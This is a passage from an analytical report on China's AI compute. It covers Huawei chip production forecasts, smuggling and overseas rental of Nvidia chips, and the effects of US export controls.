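| McGuire, aggressive, 2026 | Huawei: 2 million chips, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 6.75 million chips | 4% |
| McGuire, aggressive, 2027 | Huawei: 4 million chips | Nvidia: 10.1 million chips | 2% |
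| Institute for Progress, 2026 (quoted by Feith) | Huawei: 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | United States: 6.89 million | 1% to 2% |
| DIGITIMES, 2026 | All Chinese designers: 2.12 million high-end chips | No comparison | None |

McGuire's aggressive case has Huawei producing almost 50% more compute in 2026 than Epoch AI forecasts, but both estimates equal about 4% of Nvidia's output. The percentages are similar because McGuire also expects Nvidia to make more chips than Epoch AI does. His numbers imply that Nvidia produces more than 30 million H100-equivalents.

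Part of the large apparent gap between the Institute for Progress range and Epoch AI's higher forecast comes from the units, because the range is in B300 equivalents and the forecast is in chips. Feith doesn't say which precision the conversion to B300s uses. At 4 bits, a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as a 950, and on that basis Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips equal about 180,000 B300s, only slightly above the top of the range.

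Industry forecasts usually count chips without adjusting for speed. DIGITIMES expected Huawei to supply more than half of the 2.12 million chips. In September, 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) reported that the industry expected one Chinese company to pass 1 million chips in 2026. Both forecasts are consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, but they would also be consistent with 1.1 million.

### How earlier forecasts have done

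The September 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues came within 1% of IDC's count of about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped that year. They had the advantage of writing when the year was two-thirds over, but McGuire wrote in December and his median case was half of IDC's count. Mizuho's May forecast of 700,000 was 14% too low.

McGuire treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption and called it "double the highest public estimates", although Patel and colleagues had published a slightly higher number three months earlier. He seems to have mistaken their estimate of the number of 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support in 2026 for a 2025 forecast.

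McGuire also says SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.5 million "AI chip dies" in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected about 2.5 million dies, enough for nearly 1.5 million chips.

These mistakes make the median case a poor guide to Huawei's output, but they barely weaken McGuire's conclusion. His aggressive case has the right number of chips, and even in that case Huawei has only about 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025. That share is probably slightly too high, because the case treats all 800,000 chips as 910Cs when some were slower 910Bs.

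Patel and colleagues did less well on 2026. They wrote that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM, and that it would make fewer than in 2025 if smuggling stopped. Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million, or 1.27 million without the chips that depend on smuggled memory. Shipments could still be lower, but they would have to fall far below Epoch AI's estimate for Patel and colleagues to be right.

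Their estimate of Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's, but they missed the 750,000 chips with slower memory and the 280,000 that Epoch AI thinks the old stockpile could still support.

The substitute memory raised Huawei's chip count more than its compute, because a 950PR is about 36% slower than a 910C. Huawei's compute from HBM-equipped chips alone fell from about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 500,000 in 2026. Patel and colleagues were wrong about how many Ascends Huawei would make, but closer to the truth about those with HBM, which are the most useful for training.

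### Huawei's accelerated roadmap

The case for a faster Chinese rise begins with Huawei's plans. In September 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) set out the roadmap that most projections rely on. A year later, Huawei brought forward some of its dates. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that the 960DT, the version of the 960 with faster memory, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, one quarter early, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

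Huawei also now plans faster chips. According to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, the 960PR will have twice the expected 4-bit performance, which implies about 8 petaflops instead of 4. Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 at this precision but would be only 4.4 times as fast as the new 960PR. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, describe the updated plan as a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from fourfold in the earlier roadmap. They attribute part of the gain to a design that does more low-precision work with the same silicon.

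The Ascend 960PR's 4-bit speed helps developers who can use 4-bit numbers, mostly when running models. It has less effect on totals in H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reports 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) at 8 bits for Huawei's planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s. That is just under 2 petaflops per chip, which matches the doubling Huawei had already promised. Even if every Huawei chip in Epoch AI's 2028 projection had the 960PR's 4-bit speed, and output were measured at 4 bits, Huawei's share would rise from about 1% to 2%.

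Launching the 960DT earlier wouldn't give Huawei more memory, either. If Huawei had 10 million gigabytes of HBM, it could equip 104,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs, for a total of 53,000 H100-equivalents. The same memory would equip only 35,000 960DTs, which have 288 gigabytes each according to ServerNews, for a total of 35,000 H100-equivalents. Moving to the new chip sooner could therefore reduce Huawei's total compute in 2027. Customers would still have reason to want the 960DT, because they could build a system with the same computing power from half as many chips.

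Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes Huawei's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？* (2026) reports that Xu said Huawei was struggling to meet demand even within China and had no capacity to expand abroad in the near term. With supply this limited, finishing a design nine months early adds little to Huawei's output.

### Very large linked systems

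Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them together, which Epoch AI considers Huawei's main competitive strength. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, can connect up to 8,192 chips, compared with 384 in Huawei's CloudMatrix and 72 in Nvidia's usual system.

In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at once at their full speed of 900 gigabytes per second each, but a chip sending data outside the rack gets only 100 gigabytes per second. Huawei can't provide full-speed links among thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Each chip can put 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

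How well this works depends on the model. Many recent models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the experts over many chips so that each chip holds and reads less data. The chips then exchange many very short messages, which suits Huawei's network because the bandwidth of each link matters less. Other workloads may need large transfers between distant chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast those are.

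Large systems also break down more often because they have more parts that can fail. Huawei says, however, that its Ascend 960 system will run twice as long between failures. According to 董, the system uses 5,500 new optical modules in place of 48,000 conventional ones, which saves more than 550 kilowatts.

But linking chips together doesn't increase the supply of chips. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD has about as much 4-bit computing power as 17 of Nvidia's B300 racks, and all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. McGuire calculates that by the end of 2027, even in his aggressive case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs and fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks.

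Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes an even larger plan, a cluster of almost a million linked chips in 2027. A million Ascend 960s would need 288 million gigabytes of HBM, about twice what Chinese memory makers would supply for chips finished in 2027 if they followed Epoch AI's expansion path and yields stayed at 2026 levels.

Huawei has also shrunk its systems. It originally planned to link 15,488 chips in the Ascend 960 SuperPoD, but the version it announced in September has 4,096. 三立新聞網 reports that experts blame limited chip production and the shortage of HBM. Huawei may also have found that smaller systems perform or sell better, since customers can join several into a cluster. In July it exhibited the Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips. The new 960 system will have about as much 8-bit computing power as a full-sized 950 system, and roughly a quarter of what Huawei first planned.

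Some Chinese reports also overstate how many of the newest systems are in use. 董 writes that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says that those 1,000 systems use the older 910C and that the 950 systems have only just entered commercial use. TechNode is almost certainly right, because even at 1,024 chips each, 1,000 Ascend 950 systems would need nearly all the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the deployed systems are CloudMatrix 384s, they contain about 384,000 910Cs, which is consistent with Huawei's output.

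### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. Splitting a circuit between two layers lets engineers replace some long wires across the die with short vertical connections, so signals arrive sooner and use less energy. Stacking also fits more transistors into a given area of the package. Huawei is trying the technique on phone processors first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, and either uses 41% less power or reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. Huawei measured those last two gains at different voltages, so the chip can't deliver both at once.

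Huawei wants to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, a density comparable to that of a 1.4 nm process. This density is calculated by dividing the transistors in all layers by the area of only one. A stack of two dies uses twice as much wafer area as a single die, so stacking dies with LogicFolding gives Huawei more powerful packages but not more transistors from each SMIC wafer.

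Stacking dies could even waste wafers, because a stack of two untested dies works only if both dies do. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, about half of two-die Kirin stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. A factory can avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. The machines for that are largely free of export controls, and China seems to be buying them. Besi, the leading supplier, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

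China also has large, experienced packaging firms, and its memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, which LogicFolding requires. But removing heat from the middle of a stack will be much harder in an Ascend, which uses hundreds of watts, than in a phone processor, which uses about 10.

Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, in 2030, so the technique can't affect the output projected for earlier years. New processes also rarely start at high volume. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have nearly four times as many transistors per unit of area as the Ascend 970 of the same year. LogicFolding may well matter in the 2030s, especially if Huawei also learns to stack memory directly on logic, which would let bandwidth grow with the area of a die instead of the length of its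 edges.

### Cambricon and other designers

Projections for Huawei alone leave out a growing part of Chinese output. Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI cards in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by 华尔街见闻. Huawei shipped slightly less than half of them. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each.

Most AI chips from other Chinese companies are much weaker than Huawei's. If the 840,000 cards from these companies averaged 0.26 H100-equivalents each, like Cambricon's main chip, they would have added about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, or 41% of Huawei's 530,000. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI compute production, which implies that the others added only 25% as much compute as Huawei.

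Applying both percentages to the 2026 forecast gives a Chinese total of 1.1 to 1.24 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of Nvidia's output. Cambricon could raise that total slightly if it meets its 2026 target, which is equivalent to 130,000 H100s.

The other designers will also need Chinese HBM, so their output can't simply be added to Huawei's in later years. Epoch AI already assumes that they take 35% of CXMT's supply by 2028. If they got as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei does, all Chinese designers together would make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents from domestic HBM that year, or 1.5% of Nvidia's projected output.

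A fair comparison would also include the other American designers. If Google's chips again provide about a third as much compute as Nvidia's, as McGuire estimated for 2025, all of China's designers together will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia and Google combined. That is almost the same percentage as when Huawei is compared with Nvidia alone.

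## Foreign chips that China buys, smuggles or rents

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers probably got more of their compute from foreign chips than from Chinese ones. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, put their total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese designers supplied about 900,000 of these. Chinese firms had legally bought another 460,000 from abroad, smugglers had brought in about 450,000, and developers could use roughly 1 million more in data centres outside China.

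Public companies made nearly all the legal sales, so analysts can estimate these sales from company accounts. Smugglers don't publish sales figures, and cloud companies don't disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

### Legal purchases

Nvidia sold the A100 in China until the export controls of October 2022, then designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers to stay within the rules of the time. ChinaTalk's counts, based on Epoch AI's data, run to 2025:

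| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (until October 2022) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 (until October 2023) | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 (until October 2023) | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 (until April 2025) | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD's MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| All | 1,966,000 | about 460,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip all over the world and analysts have to guess China's share.

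Measuring the H20 in H100-equivalents greatly understates its usefulness. It has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, but its memory is unusually fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, which is about $16,000 per H100-equivalent. Chinese firms had few legal alternatives to the H20, but they are unlikely to have paid five times as much for arithmetic speed alone.

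The United States blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. By then the Chinese government had its own objections, and it restricted H20 imports. It has also pushed data centres to use domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

The same thing happened with the H200, which President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell in December 2025. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips would have given China more than a quarter as much compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. China had received none of them as of April, according to Feith.

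On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to Congress that "a small quantity of chips" had gone to China and Hong Kong. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that he described "very few shipments" compared with the number BIS had licensed. He gave no figure. Beijing had reportedly let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some chips. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the Commerce Department had approved shipments of thousands of H200s to companies including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Those chips may not all have been delivered, and even 9,000 H200s would equal only 1% of Huawei's expected output for the year.

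Feith offers several explanations for Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s. Some officials may want to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips. Others may be holding out for Blackwells, or may know that Chinese firms already smuggle or rent better chips. If the last explanation is right, the refusals are weak evidence that China has enough compute, because a developer that can use Blackwells in Malaysia has much less need for H200s.

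### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, and at the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half. The study covers finished chips and servers, so it doesn't overlap with the smuggled HBM in Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's production.

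Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers there, and combines them.

For the first, it lists 12 alleged smuggling schemes from court documents and news investigations, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for unexposed schemes. Its median assumption is that 25% of the smuggling has been exposed.

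A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that percentage. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of the alleged total. If three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest reached China, the total would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's typical 20% discount for inaccurate reporting would reduce that to about 153,000.

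| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this end of the trade gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection alone can therefore explain nearly the whole range, and the evidence on detection is thin. Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that investigators who catch a repeat offender usually uncover the earlier shipments too, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether the detection rate is 15% or 50%. The study also gives two different upper limits for that rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

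Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales inside China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and adds roughly a fifth for chips that never pass through a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

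The two results are close but not independent. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips between April and July 2025 and repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers, so both calculations probably include some of the same chips.

Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also starts from that study. CNAS acknowledged that its evidence was patchy. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock claimed by sellers implied a total of around 100,000 H100s.

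Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Both estimates could change quickly. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro case became public.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged several people at Super Micro, including a co-founder who sat on its board. Super Micro is a large server maker and one of Nvidia's biggest customers. The prosecutors allege that the group sold $2.5 billion of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to a front company in Southeast Asia. Brokers then sent most of the servers on to China. According to Feith, Reuters found that two Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers.

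Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment gives a specific value only for servers worth $510 million that reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the front company couldn't have stored or used the quantities it was buying, which supports a total much larger than $510 million. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China.

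Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg. The other 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown publicly that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

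Megaspeed's history is still suspicious. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that the company passed to a new Singaporean owner three weeks after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023. Four days later, Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider, although it had no customers or experience running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then promised to become a major customer, and Megaspeed borrowed enough to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Its suppliers needed no export licence because it was a Singaporean company on paper.

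Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. American rules allowed chip sales to a Chinese firm's affiliate inside the United States. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

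Chinese customers may have heavily used even the chips that Megaspeed can account for. An estimate of smuggling would not count these chips, since they never entered China.

### Trade records and the December hearings

Customs statistics provide a measure of smuggling that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers with the same compute per dollar as in the Super Micro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

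Smuggling seems to have grown in 2026. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), finds at least $11 billion of suspicious server shipments that year. The same conversion gives about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier smuggling. This figure is very rough because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may import freely. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers must be AI servers because shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

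They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it could power about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s, which together are as fast as 1.9 million H100s. That is well above Epoch AI's median, though the estimate covers most of another year.

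The shipments that authorities stop are tiny by comparison. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysia seized $12.2 million of servers declared as electrical components. The servers would hold about 700 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth only $13.4 million in total. These cases prove that the routes exist but are very weak evidence of how many chips move through them.

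In December 2026, House members privately questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Huang said he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips to China. Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls his answers "evasive and noncommittal".

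Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter was more forthcoming and gave detailed accounts of Nvidia's customers and their links to the Chinese government. Lawmakers concluded that nobody at Nvidia was really in charge of complying with export controls. But neither the interviews nor the hearing produced a total. Nvidia may not know the total, since many of its chips pass through server makers and distributors before they reach a data centre. McGuire argues that investigators will have to trace the chips through Nvidia's customers, one data centre at a time.

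### Renting compute abroad

Chinese firms can use advanced chips without bringing them into China by sending data to a foreign data centre, training a model there and downloading the result. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, rented servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take the finished models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited by Fortune (2025).

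Larger Chinese companies rent chips abroad on long contracts. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of that region's new capacity for five to seven years. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026, when a new American rule prohibited large ones.

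Some Chinese firms could also buy the chips outright if they kept them abroad. Feith says the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule in May 2025 without replacing the part that covered Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. For about a year, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwells without a licence. The Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many chips these subsidiaries bought.

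ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known projects and multiplies the sum to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty among the known projects is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates 670,000 from reported deals alone.

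King also calculates a ceiling of about 9 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms could in principle have rented. She starts with the up to 16 million that cloud providers outside China owned, out of about 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. She then subtracts what the leading American developers use and some chips whose owners probably don't rent them out. Other customers were using much of the remaining 9 million, so she thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000. Since that figure leaves out deals that no journalist has found, a number between the two central estimates seems most likely.

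The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and the developer in Beijing only needs to send instructions and collect results. Transferring the training data can be slow, but the engineers with the hard drives avoided that too. Distance matters more when a model has to answer users in China quickly, and legal limits on sending those users' data abroad may be a further obstacle.

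### China's total and its share of the world's compute

ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025 separate the chips inside China from those abroad:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total inside China | about 1.8 million | |
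| Rented or owned abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Half the compute inside China therefore came from Chinese-designed chips. If smuggling matched Epoch AI's median estimate, the share would be 45%. These chips still depended heavily on foreign factories. Nearly all of Huawei's chips, which account for about 700,000 of the 904,000, contained foreign memory.

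Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute Chinese firms would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He worked separately but describes his method as the less precise of the two, so the exact agreement is partly luck. A Chinese government speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, may be a better check. It included a figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the country's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China.

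The newest estimate of China's share comes from customs records that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in China, including chips it makes itself, and 72% is in the United States. China has about 18% of the chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. If ChinaTalk's proportions still hold, Chinese designers supplied about half of the 10% and foreign designers supplied the rest.

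These shares are based on where the chips are located, so a Blackwell that ByteDance rents in Johor counts toward Malaysia's share. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes compute abroad, was about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

China's share of the world's AI compute is probably falling. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. Chinese designers should add 1.1 to 1.24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would increase the compute inside China by at least 60% even without more foreign chips. But the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia would more than double the world's supply.

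## What looser or tighter export controls would do to China's compute

Chinese developers probably get more compute from foreign chips than from Chinese ones. American rules on selling and renting foreign chips could therefore change China's total compute by 2027 more than anything SMIC or CXMT is likely to achieve. Rules on memory and chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect, but they could have a larger effect on how many chips China can make in 2030.

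### The rules in December 2026

China may buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but not the newer Blackwells. President Trump announced the H200 policy in December 2025, and BIS published the details on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials decide on applications case by case. Under the rule, Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200s as it ships to American customers. It must also show that making them won't take factory capacity from American orders for similar or better chips. Chinese buyers must screen their users so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.

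A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three main changes:

- Rented compute. Restricted chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

- Shipments to five more countries. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and qualifies for an exemption.

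- Front companies. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced logic chips were restricted AI chips, unless the designer or packaging firm met set criteria. Designers without approval now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The last change should make it harder for Huawei to buy TSMC dies through another company, as it did with Sophgo. According to McGuire, the Biden administration introduced these restrictions, but the Trump administration was not fully enforcing them. BIS (2026) also postponed a deadline in the foundry rule in April. Guidance in mid-2026 confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms need licences too. In *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, Liu (2026) reports that lawyers considered this more a clarification than a new restriction.

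Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks these rules are enough, saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). He was partly defending his own department's work, since BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule.

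Congress wants to go further. In July 2026 lawmakers added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

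- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor inventories abroad.

- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of every ASML immersion DUV machine, the most advanced kind China can still get.

None of the three measures was law on 5 December. By October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). House and Senate leaders then agreed to include the three measures, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval needed. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year.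 That seems very likely, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### Selling China 3 million H200s

When Trump announced the H200 policy, McGuire estimated the effect of Nvidia selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The first year's sales would give China 3 million H100-equivalents, more than it had from all sources at the end of 2025.

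McGuire concludes that China couldn't make as much compute in one year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Later projections suggest that 2028 is too soon. Epoch AI's figures imply that all Chinese designers together would make only about 1.5 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM that year, or about 2.3 million if 750,000 chips with slower memory are included.

Compute could also become concentrated in this scenario. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the 2026 chips equally, each would get 750,000. A company that put all of its chips in one data centre would have nearly three times the computing power of xAI's Memphis site, which was the largest in operation when McGuire wrote and had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

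But 3 million chips is an assumption, and there are good reasons to treat it as an upper limit. At $40,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, almost seven times what Chinese buyers spent on all their H20s. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend little on data centres mainly because they can't get the chips. He adds that the sales would use only about 9% of Nvidia's computing output, while China provided 20% to 25% of its revenue before the controls. Both points suggest China would buy a lot more than it does now, though not necessarily 3 million chips in the first year.

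The January 2026 rule is a tighter limit. To sell China 3 million H200s, Nvidia would have to ship 6 million to American customers. Figures in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) imply that all the Nvidia AI chips installed worldwide at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 3.9 million H100s. Few American customers want millions more H200s now that they can buy newer chips, so the rule probably prevents sales on the scale McGuire feared.

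Beijing has limited H200 sales more than Washington has. China had received only a small number by late 2026, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling them under the licences and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Looser American rules can increase China's compute only if the Chinese government lets its companies buy the chips.

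### The B30A scenarios

In the autumn of 2025, the Trump administration considered a larger concession: letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for that market. Trump turned it down, but IFP's study of the proposal is still the most detailed published model of how selling China a current Nvidia chip would affect its compute.

The B30A would have had one logic die and four HBM stacks, half as many as Nvidia's B300, with half the performance at about half the price. Limiting each chip in this way does little to limit a buyer who can link thousands of them together. IFP estimates that for a B30A cluster with the same total performance as a B300 cluster, servers would cost 1.1 times as much, networking twice as much and energy 0.8 times as much. Weighted by their shares of the B300 cluster's cost, that gives:

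> 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

A Chinese developer would therefore pay about a quarter more than an American one for the same compute, and the Chinese government could easily subsidise the difference.

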